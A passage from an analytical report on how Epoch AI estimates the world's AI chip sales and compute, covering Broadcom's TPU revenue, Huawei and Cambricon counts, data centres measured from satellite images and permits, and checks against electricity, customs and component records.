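The v6e made up a tenth of the chips but more than a quarter of the compute. It does about 4.7 times as many 8-bit operations a second as the v5e and costs 1.5 times as much, so it provides about three times the compute per dollar.

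Only Google and its suppliers know the true mix of TPU versions, so Epoch AI infers it from product announcements, press coverage and conversations with experts. Epoch AI had assumed that Google moved gradually from one version to the next, but it revised its model on 29 January 2026 after experts said that the production line switches quickly, with little overlap. In the revised model, the v5e is phased out by the end of 2024 and the v6e dominates from the start of 2025. Epoch AI also slightly lowered the margins it assumes.

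The new model gave 5.3% more chips, 2.7% more spending and 36% more compute. These changes can differ so much because chips vary in price and performance. A billion dollars buys about 370,000 v5e chips (73,000 H100e) or 246,000 v6e chips (229,000 H100e). Moving spending to the v6e therefore lowers the chip count and triples the compute, while the lower margins make every chip cheaper and push the count back up.

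The revision matters because Broadcom's accounts had not changed. A reader could have checked the spending estimate against them, and the number of chips too, and found nothing wrong, even though the compute estimate was off by a third. Any method that starts from money has the same weakness, including the one used for Nvidia, but Nvidia's executives discuss the mix of chips in detail and Google's do not.

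### The latest TPU estimate

*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Venkat Somala and Josh You, November 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. The compute shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents (H100e), or 2.5 H100e per chip, up from about 2.1 the quarter before. A TPU v7 is equivalent to only 2.33 H100e, so the shipments probably included some newer, faster chips. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom began production shipments of one such chip, the TPU v8i, in its latest quarter.

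Broadcom's accounts allow a rough check on the estimate of 800,000 TPUs. Business Standard's *Broadcom raises AI chip sales forecast to $115 billion by 2028* (2026) gives its AI chip sales for the quarter as $16.7 billion, more than triple the year before. *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代 カスタムチップが性能でもGPUを凌駕* (2026), in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, dates that quarter to May through July and puts the share of custom chips at 73%. Broadcom's custom chip revenue for the quarter was therefore about $12.2 billion, as much as its revenue from all AI chips in fiscal 2024. At the v7's median price of $12,000, 800,000 TPUs would cost $9.6 billion, or 79% of that custom chip revenue. HSBC had forecast that Google would account for 78% of it in 2026. The agreement is partly luck, since the v8i's price is unknown and the two quarters may not cover the same months, but the estimate is roughly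 the right size.

The subtraction is getting harder, though. In 2024 there was one other large customer to subtract, and it had published its spending. By mid-2026 Broadcom had six customers for custom chips, including OpenAI, which had just begun to receive its first chip. Google is also no longer the only recipient of TPUs. Toyo Keizai reports large shipments of the v7 to both Google and Anthropic, and names Anthropic as Broadcom's biggest customer. SemiAnalysis puts Anthropic's commitment at more than a million TPUs, about 400,000 bought directly and 600,000 rented through Google's cloud. Anthropic may well pay a different price from Google, and the estimate must not count the rented chips as both Google's purchases and Anthropic's.

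### AMD, Huawei and Cambricon

AMD, Nvidia's largest rival in chips for general sale, reports a single revenue figure for its data centre business, which covers both AI chips and ordinary server processors. It has disclosed that AI chip revenue was more than $5 billion in 2024 and that quarterly AI chip revenue first passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI estimates the other quarters to be consistent with those two disclosures. Its estimate of AI revenue for the third quarter of 2025 is $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion, a range whose top is about 40% above its bottom. Converting that revenue into a number of chips requires an assumed price, which adds further uncertainty.

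Estimates for Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, are selected from other analysts' counts rather than calculated with a revenue model. For 2024, most analysts put sales of the Ascend 910B at 400,000 to 450,000 chips, although the *Financial Times* reported 200,000. Analysts disagree sharply about 2025.

| Estimate of Huawei's 2025 output | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
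| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 550,000 |
| Bernstein, a research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | at most 150,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

The last column applies Epoch's weights, about 0.34 for the 910B and 0.77 for the 910C, to all the counts. The Commerce Department's figure reaches 150,000 only if every chip was a 910C. The largest estimate is more than three times the smallest. Epoch AI leans towards SemiAnalysis, whose work is far more detailed than the one-line estimates in the press. It suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely in China, while Huawei had been using processors and memory from abroad.

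Those are reasonable grounds for a best guess, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei in 2025 is harder to justify. It runs from 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, which excludes both Bernstein's count and the government's. Epoch AI warns in its table notes that readers should not take Huawei's intervals "too literally". The chips' speeds are also uncertain. Published figures for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for the 910C, so the researchers assume that it is twice the 16-bit speed.

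Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese chip designer, is a listed company and reported sales of 117,436 chips in its 2025 annual report. That total includes small chips for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI estimates that these sold for about 471 yuan (roughly $65) each and, from their revenue, that Cambricon sold about 7,200 of them. That leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's AI chip.

The 471 yuan figure is based on the assumption that all 25,042 chips Cambricon produced in 2024 were Siyuan 590s, and that the other 13,900 it sold that year were small chips. But the production figure covers every product line, so some of the 25,042 may have been other chips. Outside estimates for the 590 in 2024 are also 25,000 or 26,000, which supports the assumption. By one report, Cambricon's largest customer, thought to be ByteDance, bought about 20,000 of them, or 80%, which is close to its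 79% share of Cambricon's revenue. The chip's speed is more doubtful, because Epoch AI's weight of 0.26 H100e is based on a single press report. Even so, 110,000 chips come to less than 30,000 H100e, so a large error would barely change the world total.

### Makers outside the dataset

Epoch AI leaves out several chipmakers, whose products it judges to make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most were probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has published little about its own chip, Maia. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each with specifications roughly equal to an H100's. It probably fell short, and even the full target would have added only about 2% to that year's sales. The start-ups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova sell smaller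 volumes. Consumer graphics cards are outside the scope of the estimates.

The researchers defend the 10% partly by reasoning that if an omitted company had reached AMD's size, they "would be hearing more about it". That was a fair argument in early 2026, but it will weaken as the omitted chips are deployed in large programmes. According to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Tan told investors in June that Broadcom had a contract to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of chips for OpenAI in 2027, and expected to deploy 3 gigawatts for Meta by the end of 2028. For comparison, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could draw a little over 10 gigawatts. Broadcom's figures may include power for the rest of the data centre, in which case the chips would account for only about half, but a dataset that left out both programmes would still miss a noticeable part of the growth.

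### Three growth rates

Epoch AI has published three growth rates for AI computing capacity. They are easy to mistake for successive estimates of the same thing.

| Growth per year | What grows | Makers | Unit | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | Stock, minus failed chips | Nvidia | 16-bit speed | 2019 to 2024 |
| 3.3× | Quarterly additions | Nvidia and Google at first, others from 2024 | H100e (8-bit speed) | 2022 to 2025 |
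| 2.5× | Quarterly additions | All in the dataset | H100e (8-bit speed) | Since 2024 |

Epoch AI estimated the rate of 2.3 before the sales dataset existed. It priced the Nvidia chips in its list of known AI supercomputers and found that they accounted for only about 20% of Nvidia's data centre chip revenue. It then scaled up the number of chips to match the revenue, assuming that the unknown sites had the same mix of models. It allowed three months between a chip's sale and its first use, and removed chips as they failed, assuming an average life of five years. The 90% interval is 2.2 to 2.5. The rate barely changes if the average life is three or nine years.

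This older method put the Hopper chips in use at the end of 2024 at 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, equal to about 3.0 million H100s. The sales table in Epoch AI's later work shows about 3.1 million H100e of Hopper chips sold by September 2024, the comparable date allowing three months between sale and use. A year earlier the match was worse, at about 0.46 million against 0.60 million. Both methods rely on Nvidia's revenue, so their agreement is better evidence for the mix of chip models than for the total.

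The two series differ on growth in 2023, however. Nvidia's stock grew 1.7-fold that year in the older series, while the stock of all makers grew 5.6-fold in the sales data. Some of the difference comes from the three-month delay, which moves the large sales of late 2023 into 2024. But much of it arises because the sales data start in 2022 and omit chips sold earlier, which makes the early stock too small and its growth too fast. The older series has about 0.4 million H100e of Nvidia chips from before 2022. Adding them to the sales data would cut the 2023 growth from 5.6-fold to about 2.9-fold. The omission matters only for the early years, since 0.4 million is about 2% of the stock at the end of 2025.

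The 3.3 estimate has a smaller version of the same fault, because AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the data late. Total additions in the table grew 4.1-fold between 2023 and 2024, but they grew 3.1-fold for Nvidia and Google, which have figures for both years. The published interval of 2.7 to 4.1 does not allow for this, because Epoch AI calculated it from the scatter of the quarterly points around a straight line on a logarithmic scale. That method leaves out any error that affects many quarters in the same direction, such as a wrong price or a change in coverage. The 2.5 estimate begins in 2024, so neither gap in the early data affects it.

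A constant percentage error in prices affects totals but not growth rates. If every price were 10% too high, every quarter's count would be about 9% too low and the growth rate would not change. But the errors in the Nvidia model differ between chip generations. Compared with Nvidia's own figures, the model has too many Hoppers, which dominated sales in 2024, and too few Blackwells, which dominated in 2025. If Nvidia's count is right, its sales of compute grew faster between those two years than the dataset shows.

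## Estimates from data centre sites

Company accounts show roughly how many AI chips buyers have paid for, but not where the chips went or when they started running. Data centre sites can provide some of that information. A large data centre takes a year or more to build and has rows of cooling equipment outside, so it is visible in satellite images. Researchers estimate how much power the site's computers can use, then convert that into a number of chips.

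### Measuring a building

Epoch AI learns of sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. Some leads are vague. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that resembled Amazon's in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has large cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

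Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were finished, but too coarse to show equipment. The researchers buy images in which a pixel covers 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on each cooling unit.

The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. Using the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch AI fitted a model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, its size and its number of fans. The power available to the computers, known as IT power, is then

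IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their combined capacity is 210.5 megawatts according to the model. The towers' water flow, as listed in a permit for the building, converts to about 212 megawatts.

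Permits can also be used on their own to estimate a site's power. Backup generators burn diesel, so a US data centre normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Companies often install enough of them to run the whole site, in which case their combined capacity is a good guide to its power. This is less and less true at the largest AI sites, so the researchers check the total against other evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates from company reports, cooling equipment and chip counts ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, including cooling. The researchers settled on 147 megawatts.

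Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Its estimates were closer than that where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, falling between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had tuned the model on the same comparisons. They more cautiously estimate that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time.

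Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI's model for cooling towers gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which look similar from above but remove much less heat.

### From megawatts to chips

The researchers convert power into chips by dividing a site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. Nvidia's GB200 is rated at 1,200 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to cover the other equipment, giving about 2,090 watts per chip. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could therefore run about 48,000 GB200s, or 120,000 H100e.

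Estimating a site's computing capacity requires knowing which chips it contains, which satellite images cannot show. Some owners disclose their chips. For other sites, Epoch AI uses its chip sales data and assumes that the site contains the mix its owner was buying about three months before it opened. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, Epoch AI assumes a mix of TPU v6e and v7.

A wrong assumption about compute per megawatt could cause a large error in a site's estimate. In Epoch AI's figures for late 2026, each megawatt of IT power supports about 1,240 H100e at Abilene, 790 at Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana and 480 at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The highest figure is 2.6 times the lowest, a wider gap than the usual error in the power estimate.

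Site estimates are therefore only partly independent of the sales estimates. The sales estimates can be checked against the power figures, which come from separate evidence, but not against H100e figures for sites where the researchers used sales data to guess the chips.

### The first broad count

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, made the first broad attempt to count AI compute site by site. They searched the web in 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, used a language model to extract system names from more than 20,000 pages, and checked about 2,500 candidates by hand. They also used the Top500, a voluntary ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China.

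Just over 500 systems qualified. Each had to sit on one campus and, when it began operating, have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. This threshold rose as the leading system grew. In March 2025 the leading system was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s.

The performance of systems that ranked in the top ten when they opened grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, contributing about equally to this growth. Each year, power doubled and hardware cost grew 1.9-fold.

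The United States had about 75% of the total performance in the dataset in March 2025, and China had about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the total, up from 40% in 2019. The shift towards companies is a safer finding than the country shares. Governments and universities publicise their machines more readily than companies do, so the true corporate share is probably above 80%.

The national shares are less certain. Colossus alone accounted for nearly a quarter of the American total, so one missing site of that size could change them noticeably. The dataset covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the performance of all AI supercomputers, with a similar range for China. If it covered 20% of American capacity and 10% of Chinese, the true ratio of American to Chinese capacity would be 2.5 to 1 instead of 5 to 1, and with the coverage reversed it would be 10 to 1.

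Pilz and colleagues estimated their dataset's coverage by comparing it with public reports of how many Nvidia Hopper chips (mostly H100s) various companies had bought by the end of 2024.

| Company | Hopper chips in public reports | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 170,000 (2024 only) | 8,000 | 5% |
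| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Tencent | 230,000 (2024 only) | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |

The reports vary in quality. The Microsoft range is the researchers' own estimate, not a company claim. They took a bank's estimate that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue in 2023, assumed the same share for 2024, and applied it to estimates of H100 production ranging from 2.5 million to 4.5 million. The range for coverage is wide because nobody outside Nvidia knew how many H100s existed.

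Later sales data support the overall figure. Alone, the American, Chinese and European systems in the dataset total about 1 million H100e, or about 15% of the world stock of 6.9 million that Epoch AI's sales table gives for the end of 2024.

Coverage was low mainly because the method relied on public reports. A cloud company may announce its largest cluster to impress customers, but it has little reason to announce its other clusters. The dataset includes less than 4% of the estimated production of Google's TPUs. The dates are also imprecise, because for most systems the researchers had to use the date of the first public report, which they expected to be weeks or months after the system began operating.

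### Tracking the largest sites

Looking for buildings instead of announcements gave much better coverage. Epoch AI estimates that its *AI data centers* dataset covered 44% of global AI compute in September 2026 with only 86 sites. By late November it had 99 sites, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts.

Epoch AI put coverage at 46% on 3 December, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Across that interval, compute outside the known sites ranges from about a quarter of the amount inside them to more than twice as much. The estimate also depends on sales data, which are used to calculate the world total. In March, for example, Epoch AI compared 5.2 million H100e at its known sites with 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025, allowing three months for installation, and got 26%.

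The compute at known sites sets a minimum for world compute, but it can't be scaled up to a world total unless that total is already known. It is also a poor measure of growth. The known sites' share of world compute rose from 26% to 44% between March and September, which would make their combined compute grow 1.7-fold even if world compute had not changed. Some of the rise in share may have come from new chips going mostly to very large sites, rather than from researchers locating more existing sites, but the two effects can't be separated using the combined figure alone.

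The missing compute is probably spread over many sites. The institute has concentrated on the largest ones, mostly in the United States, and data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a substantial share. Amazon's standard buildings are a particular problem because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

Missing small sites does not matter for the size of the largest one, so that series is on firmer ground.

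| Date | Largest known site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, xAI | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus, Meta | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

Epoch AI fitted a trend to the records up to May 2026 and found that they grew 3.3 times a year, doubling every seven months. The latest record fits this trend well, as Colossus 2 in November had 3.1 times the compute that New Carlisle had eleven months earlier. The record for IT power has grown more slowly, at about 2.3 times a year, doubling about every ten months. This implies that compute per watt at the largest sites has improved by about 1.4 times a year.

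The trend for compute is based on only ten past records, each of them uncertain. The researchers expect the true capacity of a record site to be within a factor of 1.3 of their estimate 80% of the time, and the true opening date to be within three months. For other sites they use a factor of 1.5 and six months. Errors in the dates matter about as much as errors in capacity, because when the record doubles every seven months, a three-month error in the date is equivalent to a 35% error in capacity. The researchers added random errors of these sizes to the data 1,000 times and got growth rates of 2.3 times a year at the 5th percentile and 5.1 times a year at the 95th.

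Measured on the same basis, the pace of growth has barely changed since the study by Pilz and colleagues. They found that leading company systems measured at 8 bits, as in the newer data, grew 3.2 times a year, with an interval of 2.8 to 3.6, compared with 3.3 times a year now. Their lower rate of 2.5 times a year uses 16-bit speed and includes government machines, which grew slowly.

### Seeing capacity before it opens

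Construction at data centre sites shows capacity that will open a year or more later, whereas sales figures describe the past. Epoch AI publishes projections for each site, based on permits, construction progress and company plans. Some of the projections it made in June 2026 were for dates that have now passed.

| Site | June projection | Late November estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million by July | 1.48 million |
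| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million by November | 1.02 million |
| New Carlisle | 0.82 million by late June | 0.82 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 0.74 million by mid-June | 0.77 million |
| Prometheus | 1.0 million by October | 0.77 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 0.99 million by mid-November | less than 0.77 million |

Epoch AI's late-November list of the five largest sites does not include Cedar Rapids, an Iowa site built by the developer QTS, so its capacity must be below that of the fifth. Three projections were nearly right, two sites fell short by more than a fifth, and Colossus 2 ended up a third larger than projected. This is a weak test because Epoch AI is checking its projections against its own later estimates, so an error in a site's power or chip type that affected both would not show. Still, it suggests that projections from site evidence are reasonably accurate a few months ahead,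 and that construction delays are the main risk.

Projections several years ahead are less reliable because some local governments publish no permits and companies change permitted plans. Microsoft, for example, paused work on the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

### The Trainium2 error

Early in 2026, Epoch AI tried to estimate the total number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by scaling up from known sites. Amazon had not disclosed the total, but satellite images and company statements gave a reasonable idea of the number at two sites that Amazon had built for Anthropic, at New Carlisle and in Madison County. According to Epoch AI's later figures, New Carlisle had about 714,000 Trainium2s at the end of 2025 and Madison County about 320,000, just over 1 million in total.

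The rest had to come from assumptions about what share of all Trainium2s these sites held:

total = chips at the two sites / (the sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

This gave the estimate of 2.5 million chips in Epoch AI's January figures. On 5 February, Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI used that figure to cut its estimate in March.

The error of about 0.7 million H100e was just under 5% of the world total of more than 15 million that The Decoder reported, which still included the mistaken estimate. It was 3.6% of the later figure of 20.2 million for the end of 2025. The 80% error for one chip therefore had little effect on the world total, but it badly distorted Amazon's share.

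The site estimates probably did not cause the error. Epoch AI has since published a version of the calculation in which the two sites held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s, and Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2s. It described the second range as a "rough guess". Together, these ranges put 42% to 77% of all Trainium2s at the two sites, which implies a total of between about 2.5 million and 1.35 million chips. If the site counts are right, Amazon's disclosure implies a share of 74%, near the top of that range, so the chips were more concentrated at the two sites than the researchers had assumed.

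That version of the model gives a central estimate of 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The correct figure falls just inside that interval. A simpler source would have been more accurate. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley forecast, from its estimate of the chipmaker TSMC's packaging capacity, that 1.1 million Trainium2s would be made that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI now assigns to 2024 gives 1.4 million.

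### Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia

Sites in China are harder to measure, as Cottier and Bye (2026) show in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. Huawei's campus at Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The north zone has few cooling towers, so the researchers concluded that the zone probably does not hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

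The site's substation and backup generators also support the figure. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the researchers put the substation's capacity at 304 megawatts and the generators' at 230.

The images also helped show which buildings were running. In one, water vapour appeared to rise from a cooling tower, and in others, coloured ghosts around the fans were a sign that the blades were turning. The resulting timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows land clearing in October 2023, the first AI building in operation by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August. The fourth should open in late December 2026. The researchers took its September completion date from a local government notice and allowed three more months to install servers.

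The amount of compute is much less certain, because cooling towers indicate how much equipment a building can support but not how much is installed. The researchers reduced the power by about a quarter, to 170 megawatts for the three working buildings, because server racks across the whole Horinger district were reportedly 76% occupied. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate that the buildings held 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, assuming four months between sale and use.

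The total for Horinger is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of the interval is almost four times the bottom, compared with about 1.7 times for the 80% range of a record site. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 later in November lowers that to 5.5%. Horinger is far behind at any value in the interval, since even 141,000 H100e is less than a tenth of Colossus 2.

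Horinger is a relatively easy case because Huawei presumably uses its own chips. A Chinese cloud company might use Huawei's chips, Nvidia chips bought legally before export controls tightened, or smuggled ones, so a megawatt could represent very different amounts of compute. Chinese owners also have reasons to disclose little. The United States has sanctioned several Chinese supercomputing centres, and Chinese organisations stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022. Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese systems because web pages cited in earlier reports had disappeared or been replaced with malware.

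Most of Huawei's chips have not been located. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and Horinger accounts for little more than a tenth of them. After a broad search of China's main data centre hubs, Cottier and Bye found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger in size. Even if both were as large and held only 910Cs, about two-thirds of the chips would be elsewhere.

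## Estimates from electricity, trade and component records

Researchers can check estimates of AI chip sales against records kept for other purposes. Energy agencies estimate data centres' electricity use, customs offices record hardware that crosses borders, and companies that make parts for AI chips publish some of their revenue figures. None of these sources gives the number of AI chips, so each check requires a conversion, which adds its own errors.

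### Electricity

The conversion starts from the chips' combined thermal design power (TDP). A whole data centre draws about twice that, and a year has 8,760 hours, so

electricity in a year (TWh) = combined TDP (GW) × 2 × load × 8.76

where load is the average share of its maximum power that the site really draws. Nobody publishes this share for the world's AI chips. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, so the average must be well below 100%. A load of 70% is a reasonable guess.

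The calculation also needs the number of chips running during the year, which is lower than the number sold by year-end. In Epoch AI's quarterly table, the chips sold from 2022 to September 2024 have a combined TDP of about 4.1 gigawatts. If installation takes three months, those chips were running at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's January 2026 total was just over 10 gigawatts. It included few of Nvidia's sales after October, so it roughly matches the chips running at the end of 2025. The average for the year was therefore about 7 gigawatts, which comes to 86 TWh at 70% load.

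The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. According to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, that was 17% more than in 2024, while global electricity demand grew 3%. On the estimate above, AI chips would account for about 18% of data centre use. This share is plausible, but it is a weak check on the estimate, because five times as many chips would still use less than 485 TWh.

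A comparison with AI data centres alone is more informative. The IEA reports that electricity consumption by "AI-focused" data centres rose 50% in 2025 and projects that it will triple by 2030. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, gives the 2030 figure as about 465 TWh, which implies about 155 TWh in 2025 and 103 TWh in 2024. The 2024 and 2025 estimates are rounded and worked backwards from a projection, so they could easily be 10% out.

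| | Average TDP of running chips | Their electricity use at 70% load | AI-focused data centres (IEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.3 GW | 28 TWh | 103 TWh |
| 2025 | 7 GW | 86 TWh | 155 TWh |
| Increase | 4.7 GW | 58 TWh | 52 TWh |

In both years the IEA figure is about 70 TWh higher than the chip count implies, so the two estimates show similar increases. A higher load can't explain the gap, since even at 100% the chips would have used only 123 TWh in 2025. Omitted chips explain a little of it. Nvidia's chips from before 2022 would add about 6 TWh if they were all A100s, and the makers that Epoch AI leaves out, which account for less than 10% of world compute, might add another 9 TWh. Most of the gap probably arises because the IEA's category covers whole data centres, and so may include many ordinary servers and older machines.

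If that other equipment used about the same amount of electricity in both years, it would not contribute to the increase, and the comparison would support Epoch AI's count of new chips. But the agreement depends on the assumed load, since the chips' increase would be 41 TWh at 50% load and 74 TWh at 90%.

The two estimates are also less independent than they look. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030* reports that near-term server shipments were a "key input" to the IEA's 2025 projections. If the IEA also uses shipments to estimate past consumption, both estimates rest partly on the same kind of evidence. The IEA publishes a separate series for accelerated servers, which contain AI chips or similar processors. *Energy demand from AI* attributes the growth of their electricity use mainly to AI. This series is closer in scope to a chip count than figures for whole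 data centres are.

Estimating compute from electricity requires a guess about the mix of chips. One gigawatt of TDP is equivalent to 0.8 million H100e if the chips are A100s, 1.4 million if they are H100s and 2.1 million if they are GB200s. At 70% load, the IEA's increase of 52 TWh corresponds to about 4.2 gigawatts of TDP, which is 6 million H100e if the new chips were all H100s and 9 million if they were all GB200s. Epoch AI's sales data imply that the average running stock rose by about 7 million H100e between the two years. A figure between 6 and 9 million is expected, because both chip generations were going into service in 2025.

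Electricity figures can show whether chips are idle, which company accounts cannot. If sales kept doubling while consumption levelled off, either chips would be accumulating in warehouses or owners would be switching off old ones as fast as they installed new ones. The IEA says it will keep updating its outlook, so anyone could repeat the comparison each year. But the underlying data are limited, because the IEA found that open data policies cover only 10% of global electricity consumption. Operators also often reserve more grid capacity than they need at first and fill their buildings gradually, so the size of a grid connection is a poor measure of current use.

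### Trade

Nearly all AI chips cross at least one border, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and most buyers are elsewhere. Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System, a common set of six-digit codes, none of which is specific to AI chips. Heading 8471 covers all computers, including laptops and AI servers, and AI servers usually fall under 8471.50. Tom's Hardware notes that accelerators can also enter as computer parts under 8473.30, along with many cheaper components. A processor shipped on its own belongs under 8542.31, which also covers the processors used in washing machines.

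*AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, from the trade data site OEC, uses code 854231 as a stand-in for AI hardware. World imports under that code fell to $304 billion in 2023, which the site attributes to companies running down inventories. Sales of AI compute grew roughly sixfold that year, so phones, cars and personal computers evidently affected the total far more than AI did.

Hong Kong was the largest importer under the code, with $61.2 billion, or 20% of the world total, because traders there buy chips and send them on. A chip that reaches China through Hong Kong may therefore appear twice in a sum of world imports. The United States accounted for only 5%, although it had most of the known AI supercomputers. Many AI chips enter the country inside servers, which have a different code.

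Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, has no row of its own in BACI, a widely used trade database. World Trade Atlas notes that BACI includes it under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified). Taiwan's own monthly figures put its exports of computer systems to Malaysia at $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. At SemiAnalysis' price for racks of GB200s, $1.87 billion would buy about 40,000 chips, or 100,000 H100e. The customs data don't show how much of the total was GB200 racks, but ordinary computers are unlikely to account for a 550-fold rise in two years.

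Analysts can also compare two countries' records of the same trade, a method known as mirror statistics. For example, Malaysia's recorded exports to China should roughly equal China's recorded imports from Malaysia. Small differences are normal because import values, unlike export values, usually include freight and insurance, and because goods that leave in December may arrive in January.

Juniewicz applied this method to servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026). China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Freight and timing can't account for a sixfold difference, but other innocent explanations are possible. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the last destination they know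 of. If a Malaysian factory sends servers to Hong Kong and a trader there sends them on to the mainland, China will list Malaysia as the origin and Malaysia will list Hong Kong as the destination. The two countries may also record the same machine under different codes.

On their own, the figures show only that the two sets of records differ by $3.2 billion, not what was in the servers. Even if all of that money had been spent on GB200 racks, it would have bought about 170,000 H100e, less than 1% of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A discrepancy this size could substantially change an estimate of one country's share, but it barely affects a world total.

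Both countries' records in a mirror comparison also depend on what shippers declare. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the shippers had declared the servers as electric components. If they had used the same description at both ends, the two countries' records would have matched even though both were wrong.

Customs data are still the easiest of these sources to use every year. Governments publish them monthly, under codes that change only every few years, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) have used them to build a monthly series of global AI-related imports starting in January 2022. The series can show changes in direction and the routes hardware takes after its first sale, neither of which appears in Nvidia's accounts because they record only sales to its direct customers. Customs data also cover chips that never appear in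 sales figures, such as TPUs that Google moves between its sites in different countries.

### Packaging and memory

Component records come closest to measuring production. An AI chip needs logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging to join the two. Nearly every leading AI chip uses TSMC's CoWoS packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. Because every chip needs all three inputs, the scarcest one limits how many chips the industry can make.

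Epoch AI calculates how close Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon came to that ceiling. It takes its own estimates of their chip sales and adds chips that the companies had made but not sold. It then works out how much of each component those chips needed, using their size, their memory and the share that fail in manufacturing. For packaging, for example,

wafers needed = chips / (chips per wafer × share that survive packaging)

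A wafer here is a disc of silicon on which TSMC assembles many chips at once. TSMC packages chips about eight weeks before they are sold, so Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the packaging for each quarter's sales to the quarter before.

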